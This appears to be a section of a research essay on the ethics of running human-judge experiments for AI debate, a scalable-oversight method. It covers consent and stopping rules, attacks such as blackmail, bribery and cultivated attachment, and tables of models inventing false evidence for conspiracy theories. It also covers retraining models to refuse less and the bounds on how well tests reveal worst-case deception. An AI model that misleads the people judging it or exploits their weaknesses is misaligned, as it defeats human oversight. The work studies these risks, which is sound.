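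The consent page could read:

> You will judge ten debates about short science-fiction stories. You won't see the stories beforehand. AI systems write both sides. In every debate, one side defends the right answer and the other defends a wrong one. The wrong side will try to mislead you. It may make false statements, or use true ones to give you a false impression. In five debates, we chose its arguments from many versions because they seemed most likely to convince people. At the end, we will tell you which five. Highlighted text is always a real quotation from the story. We will show you the right answer after each debate. We will also send you a short survey one to four weeks later. You can stop at any time, and we will pay you for the time you have spent. You can ask us to delete your answers.

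The study then runs in this order:

1. The team pilots the correction on 60 other people, who each judge two debates about spare stories. Half see only the right answer afterwards. The others also see the passage that settles the question and an explanation of how the false side misled them. The team surveys everyone a week later and adopts the correction that left fewer false beliefs. The pilot adds 120 false cases to the total.
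2. The first 20 of the 200 judges strike out any themes they want to avoid, read the consent page and answer a few questions to show that they understood it.
3. Each judge states her confidence in both answers, reads the debate, and states her confidence again.
4. She immediately sees the correction, before the next debate begins.
5. After ten debates, she goes through the staged disclosure and can ask the team to delete her data.
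6. The first 20 judges take the survey after one week. If the results don't trigger the stopping rule, the other 180 go through the same steps and take the survey after four weeks.

The survey asks each judge about the ten questions she judged and ten that she didn't. For each, she again divides 100% between the two answers. The team counts a false belief whenever she puts at least 75% on the wrong one. Some people will do this by guessing, so the measure of leftover belief is

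$$L = s_{\text{judged}} - s_{\text{unseen}},$$

where each *s* is the share of answers that meet the 75% threshold. If the shares are 12% and 4%, then *L* is 8 percentage points. Across the 1,800 debates that the later group judged, that would mean about 144 false beliefs that the study caused and failed to correct. Unlike an average change in belief, this count doesn't let successful corrections hide failed ones.

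Under the stopping rule, the team pauses the study and consults the ethics board if any judge reports serious distress. It also pauses if more than 20 of the first group's 200 answers about debated stories show a false belief. If the true rate of false beliefs were 5%, this second condition would be met in only about one in a thousand studies, but if the rate were 15%, it would be met about 97% of the time. These figures hold only if the answers are independent. Answers from the same judge probably aren't, so the rule would be somewhat less reliable in practice.

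The main result would be fairly precise. If judges erred in 15% of the ordinary debates and 20% of the optimised ones, the difference would be 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of a little over 3. About 350 debates would end with a judge believing something false about a story, and the judge would see the correction within about a minute. The value of *L* would also give an ethics board a measured failure rate to start from if it later had to consider a more serious subject.

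### From stories to health and politics

A judge who sees through a lie about Pashkov may still believe one about her blood pressure. Researchers choose obscure stories because judges have no stake in them. When the subject is a judge's own health or politics, a debater can exploit her fears and loyalties. Irving and Askell leave open whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. They note that expertise often doesn't, although the ability to evaluate arguments might.

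The best available reply is the COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Strong beliefs therefore didn't stop it from helping. Debate also misled judges less often than consultancy did. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Among all judges who began with a correct answer but little confidence in it, 11.8% abandoned it after a debate and 40.7% after a consultancy.

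Debate therefore did better than a single adviser on a subject people care about, as it had with stories. But part of the advantage may have come from the judges, because all 68 did the consultancies first and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. Among sceptics, the advantage over consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate raised judges' accuracy on stories from 60% to 88%, a gain of 28 points and four times the gain on COVID-19 claims. The two experiments used different models and different judges, so the subject may not explain the whole gap. But a developer would be taking a serious risk by expecting 88% accuracy on medical questions because judges had achieved it on stories.

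Irving and Askell argue that findings about which form of debate is more reliable are more likely to generalise than findings about how accurate a given form is. Story experiments are well suited to such comparisons. They are also more informative when judges fail than when they succeed. If an optimised argument fools most people about a story, even though they expected an attack and heard a rebuttal, a developer has good reason to worry that the same technique would work elsewhere. The worry could be excessive for subjects people know well, since background knowledge helps them reject false advice.

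The COVID-19 experiment can't show whether people resist optimised lies about a disease, because the researchers didn't select the debaters' arguments for their power to mislead. But researchers could test part of the objection without such lies by having the same people judge optimised debates about stories and ordinary debates about contested claims, with a tested correction after each. If the best judges of the stories were no better than the rest on the contested claims, researchers would have little reason to treat skill with stories as evidence of skill at judging other kinds of debate.

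## Adversarial tests that cannot ethically be run

A debater trained only to win verdicts has no reason to limit itself to argument. It could threaten the judge, bribe her, spend a month befriending her or use private information about her. Debate experiments on short stories exclude these methods, which is partly why the experiments are safe to run. In this section, an attack means any method, including argument, that an opponent might use to get a wrong verdict.

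### Attacks that consent and debriefing don't make acceptable

An experiment can test how a judge responds to blackmail only if she believes the threat. If she knows that the researchers have made it harmless, she has no reason to fear it, and her verdict is little evidence of how she would respond to a real one. But to make her believe it, the researchers must deceive her in a way they can expect to frighten her badly. The American Psychological Association's code forbids such deception however valuable the results, and telling her afterwards that the danger was invented does not spare her the fear. Researchers can run a much weaker version in which the debater may take a dollar from the judge's bonus, under a rule she accepted at the start.

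Bribery does a different kind of harm. A judge who secretly takes money for a false verdict learns something about herself that she never agreed to find out, which was one of Baumrind's objections to Milgram's obedience experiments. Researchers could instead openly allow an adviser to offer her up to $5 for choosing its answer. But if the rules let her accept, she does nothing wrong by accepting, so the experiment measures how she weighs $5 against a correct answer, not whether she can be corrupted.

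Testing attacks on a judge's private weaknesses raises a problem of consent. An opponent that knew about her debts or a recent bereavement could build its case around them. Researchers who collected such facts secretly would violate her privacy, as the Zurich team did when it profiled Reddit users. If they asked for the facts openly and explained why, she would expect the attack. They can still personalise arguments with what she volunteers about the subject under debate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an expanded report of the experiments with an adviser that had permission to lie. Participants explained why they found a conspiracy theory partly believable, and the AI received this explanation as its first message.

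The ban on severe distress applies only to deceptive research, so an ethics board could in principle approve a distressing debate if the researchers described it beforehand and the judges agreed to it, as people agree to watch frightening films. The board would still have to consider that a panicking judge may fail to use her right to stop. Mild pressure that the researchers announce, such as a short deadline or a rude opponent, is easier to approve.

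Manipulating a judge over several weeks becomes hard to justify when the AI cultivates an attachment in order to exploit it. The length alone doesn't make it unacceptable, since Kalla's chatbot argued about economic policy for eight weeks and participants in Yun and colleagues' study also talked with theirs for weeks. But the judge consents on the first day, before she has become attached to the AI. If she comes to rely on the friendship, she loses it when the debriefing reveals its purpose, so a thorough debriefing does more harm here than a vague one. A permissible version would keep the weeks of contact but tell the judge that the AI is an adversary, use harmless questions, and give her a correction after every session.

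False claims can also cause harm before anyone corrects them. A person told that she can safely stop her blood-pressure tablets may skip that evening's dose, and someone given the wrong election date may miss the vote. Researchers couldn't plausibly call such a study minimal risk if participants were free to act on the claim. They can instead use the same persuasive technique on a question that nobody will act on, or correct the claim before participants can act on it.

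### Experiments that need real acts or unaware subjects

In their fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, Costello and colleagues tested whether people whom an AI had persuaded of a conspiracy theory would spread it. For ethical reasons, they didn't have anyone post anything. Instead, participants wrote a mock social-media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. A real post would have reached readers who had never consented to the experiment and whom the researchers couldn't debrief.

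The mock posts changed much less than the beliefs did. Participants' belief in the theory rose by 23.2 points on a 100-point scale when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 argued for it, and by 20.9 when xAI's Grok 4 did. The proportion of participants who wrote a post supporting the theory and said they would probably share it rose by less than nine percentage points with either model, and both increases could be due to chance. This is reassuring if people behave online as they say they would, which the experiment can't show. A developer still wouldn't know whether a supervisor who came to believe a falsehood would act on it.

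Other experiments work only if the subjects don't know about them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* considers a debate version of a hiring study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés. They randomly gave the résumés names that sounded white or African American, and the names changed how often employers replied. In a debate about whether to call an applicant back, one side might expose an argument that relied on the name, and so talk the judge out of discriminating. Irving and Askell acknowledge that such an experiment would have to differ from the original, because the employers didn't know they were in one.

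Irving and Askell worry that an AI system could learn to put its arguments in coded racial language. Judges who know that researchers are watching may take care to look fair, which would make appeals to prejudice seem less effective than they are. Running the debates inside a real company's hiring process would hide the experiment from the judges, but applicants could lose jobs because of it. In the nearest acceptable version, researchers invent the applicants and tell judges that they won't learn the exact purpose until the end, though some judges will guess it.

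### The human cost of searching for attacks

Finding even permitted attacks takes a lot of people. Khan and colleagues spent five weeks refining their experiment, during which judges received seven batches of questions and gave 2,362 judgements. The main test added only 953. The whole project collected 6,476 judgements and took more than a thousand hours of the judges' time.

Each round of refinement needed new questions, because a judge who had already seen a debate about why Pashkov sold the weapons would answer that question partly from memory the second time. Khan and colleagues used these rounds to test different models, instructions and argument lengths, which is a much smaller task than finding the most misleading argument for each question. They had a language model choose among 16 candidate arguments.

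Suppose a team wanted people to make that choice instead. Showing each of 16 false arguments on one question to a different group of 25 judges would take 400 judges. Those judges could go on to other questions, but the team couldn't use them for a second round on this one. If the team rewrote the best arguments and tested 16 new ones each time, five rounds would take 2,000 people.

The result would also be less certain than it looked. With 25 judges, an argument that really fools 40% of people will often appear to fool 30% or 50%. If all 16 arguments really fooled 40%, the highest-scoring one would typically appear to fool about 57%. The team would therefore need more judges, who had seen none of the 16, to measure how often the apparent winner really fools people.

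At a 40% success rate, each round of 400 judges leaves 160 people believing something false until the debriefing, and that number rises with every round if the search is going well. An ethics board can reasonably ask whether the tenth round will teach the researchers enough to justify misleading another 160 people or more.

Testing misleading arguments on language models spares human judges, but the arguments that mislead models may differ from those that mislead people. Khan and colleagues found signs of this when they used models as judges to rate debaters with Elo, the system that ranks chess players. GPT-4 Turbo scored 141, Claude 2.1 scored 79 and GPT-3.5 scored −60. With human judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 had very similar results despite the large gap in their ratings.

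When Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, the models judging them became more accurate, because the extra skill helped the honest side more. In consultancy, greater persuasiveness made the judges less accurate. The debate result supports debate as a method, but both debaters improved together, so it doesn't show what would happen if the dishonest debater found a trick the honest one couldn't answer.

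### What the largest consented studies can reach

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest experiments of this kind, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute supported the work, which first appeared in June 2026. In most conversations, a participant discussed a British policy question by text with either a frontier AI model or a person. The human persuaders included championship debaters and professional canvassers, and the best could win £1,000.

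The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers coached the debaters and made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

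The ethical arrangements were fairly ordinary. A research ethics committee at the University of Oxford and the institute's Research Assurance Board approved the work, and every participant gave informed consent. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Participants could leave after their second exchange. The institute has published 24 example conversations but withholds the rest, because they often contain personal details and because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

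Adversarial judge tests can produce a list of arguments that reliably fool judges. Such a list would help anyone who wanted to fool them, so researchers who find strong attacks may have to withhold the attacks from other scientists who could check the results.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as many people as the participant pool, their schedule and their budget allowed. To find good human persuaders, they ran a separate tournament about half the size of the main study, with 1,154 contestants and 9,475 further conversations. The winners moved opinions by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary participants, but were still much less persuasive than the AI.

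One of the experiments did measure a real act, giving to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked with a canvasser. The researchers could ask for real money because donating a few pence harms nobody, but Costello and colleagues couldn't ask participants to publish real posts about chemicals in the sky.

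The study by Hackenburg and colleagues was large, but it didn't test the attacks that would be unethical to run. They instructed the AI to persuade people with information, the stakes were low, and they leave the effect of repeated conversations to future work. Everyone had also volunteered. People who would refuse such a conversation may respond differently, and a study that requires consent can't include them.

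### AI models that refuse to mislead

A test can also be too weak because the AI won't try to mislead the judges. The New York University group had this problem in its two 2024 pilots on computer code, which used judges who couldn't program. In the second pilot, Claude 3 Opus refused to help when its instructions suggested lying, so the researchers had to remove every explicit instruction to mislead.

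The dishonest advisers were unconvincing in both pilots. In the first, which used GPT-4 Turbo, one adviser had to defend the wrong output of a simple function and appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" meaning. Judges saw through the advisers so often that the researchers dropped the project. The researchers didn't count this as evidence that people can supervise systems that know more than they do, because the systems were too poor at deception for a fair test.

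Newer models differ greatly in this respect. Costello and colleagues instructed four of them to argue for conspiracy theories and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. An automated evaluator then checked whether each model had tried.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% |
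| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

In most of its conversations, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was assigned to promote, and participants' belief fell by 14 points. A researcher who looked only at the assignment and the change in belief might conclude that people are immune to false arguments.

A smaller amount of refusal would be harder to notice. Suppose an adviser fools 40% of judges when it tries but, like GPT-5.2, tries in only 21.4% of sessions, and suppose judges make no mistakes in the rest. The measured error rate is then

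$$0.214 \times 0.40 \approx 8.6\%.$$

When the adviser tries to fool judges, it succeeds two times in five. Judges appear to resist it more than nine times in ten because that figure includes sessions in which it didn't try. Researchers should therefore report how often the adviser tried, and calculate judges' accuracy separately for the sessions in which it did.

Researchers can also use a model that refuses less, such as the modified GPT-4o in Costello and colleagues' first experiment. It attempted persuasion in 97% of its conversations in favour of a theory, but the ordinary GPT-4o in the second experiment did so just as often, so the extra training was unnecessary in that case. Such training could make a large difference for a model like GPT-5.2. Developers can retrain their own models this way, while outside researchers may have to get access from the developer or use a weaker model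 that they can retrain themselves.

### The highest error found is a lower bound

Every restriction so far removes attacks from the test without removing them from the world. Let *A* be all the attacks that an opponent could use, *P* the ones that researchers may ethically test and *T* the ones they actually test. If *e*(*a*) is the share of judges who decide wrongly under attack *a*, then

$$\max_{a \in T} e(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in P} e(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} e(a).$$

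The left side is the highest error rate among the tested attacks, and the right side is the worst case. If the strongest tested attack fools 35% of judges, the worst case could be anywhere from 35% to 100%. A longer search narrows the gap between *T* and *P* but cannot close the gap between *P* and *A*.

The 35% has to come from judges whose results were not used to choose the attack. Otherwise it may be the highest of many estimates partly by chance, and the true rate could be lower. The inequality also assumes that the supervisors who later use debate are no better than the experiment's judges and work under the same conditions. If they have better training or more time, their worst-case rate could be below 35%.

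Irving and Askell point out that researchers can train debaters, let them practise and keep the winners, and still not know whether a better strategy exists. They also suggest that a negative result may be easier to believe than a positive one. The inequality gives one reason, since one successful attack can show that the worst case is bad, but failed attacks can't rule that out, however many there are.

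Failed attacks do provide some information, and the reasoning used earlier for a pilot with 20 judges shows how much. Suppose judges make no mistakes in *n* independent trials. If their true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%.

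| Error rate to rule out | Trials without a mistake | Judging time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 7.5 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 750 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 7,500 hours |

The bound of 1% holds only for the mix of attacks in those 300 trials. If the researchers used ten kinds of attack 30 times each, the bound for any one kind is about 10%. An opponent in training would soon concentrate on whichever kind worked best, and 10% would then be the relevant figure. For a kind of attack the researchers never tried, the trials provide no bound, and the error rate could be 100%.

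Repeated trials with the same judge also provide less information than trials with different judges. If 30 judges see ten attacks each, and the correlation between results from the same judge is 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 2%.

Even a test as large as Hackenburg and colleagues' study would leave room for many errors. If judges made no mistakes in 18,978 independent trials, the upper bound on their error rate would still be about one in 6,300. Irving and Askell can't rule out that training an advanced system from human judgement would take tens of millions of short interactions. At one error in 6,300, ten million interactions would include almost 1,600 wrong verdicts.

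### Can permitted attacks stand in for forbidden ones?

A researcher might reply that the forbidden attacks needn't be tested because they exploit the same human weaknesses as the permitted ones. A threat and a short deadline, for example, may both work by stopping the judge from thinking carefully. If so, judges who cope better than others with the deadline should also cope better with the threat, and a form of debate that helps with one should help with the other. Medical researchers reason similarly when they use tests on cells or animals to estimate a poison's safe dose for people.

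For this to work, researchers would need evidence that the two attacks share a mechanism. Hackenburg and colleagues' work suggests what such evidence might look like. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Limiting the AI's speed and length cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it became less persuasive. A researcher could use that relationship to predict the effect of a persuader who makes 20 claims. The prediction would not apply to blackmail, which may require only one claim.

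Researchers would also need to know how the effect grows with the strength of the attack. In a hypothetical experiment, advisers openly offer judges money to choose the wrong answer, and wrong verdicts rise from 20% with no offer to 21% at $1, 22% at $2 and 25% at $5. A straight line through these points would reach 70% at $50 and an impossible 120% at $100. The rise must slow at some point, but offers of up to $5 don't show where. Some judges may also refuse every small offer and accept a large one.

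Researchers would then have to check the prediction against a forbidden attack that they didn't cause. Court records of bribery and blackmail could help, as could studies of people who lost money to a long-running fraud. This evidence is incomplete, because successful manipulation often goes unnoticed and victims may be ashamed to report it. Researchers could still use it to test whether people who do well on the permitted tests are less likely to have succumbed to a real attack.

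The evidence so far gives researchers little basis for using permitted measures of persuasion to predict the effect of a threat, since these measures can fail to predict even each other. Costello and colleagues found large changes in belief but small changes in what people said they would post. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour, and information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action.

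Like story experiments, stand-ins are more useful for comparing forms of debate. If judges who can question the debaters resist flattery, deadlines and small bribes better than judges who can't, they may well resist larger bribes better too.

Developers can also try to keep the forbidden attacks from reaching the judge. If judges are anonymous and meet a debater only once, the debater can't befriend them and will struggle to exploit their private lives. A filter could remove threats and offers of money from the transcript. Engineers can test the filter with invented threats that frighten nobody, because they only need to check whether the text gets through. Irving and Askell suggest limiting debaters to styles that people judge well, such as calm, factual statements, though they add that people might turn out to judge emotional debates better. A filter for style would not stop paltering,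 which misleads through calm, true statements, but researchers can already test paltering on people.
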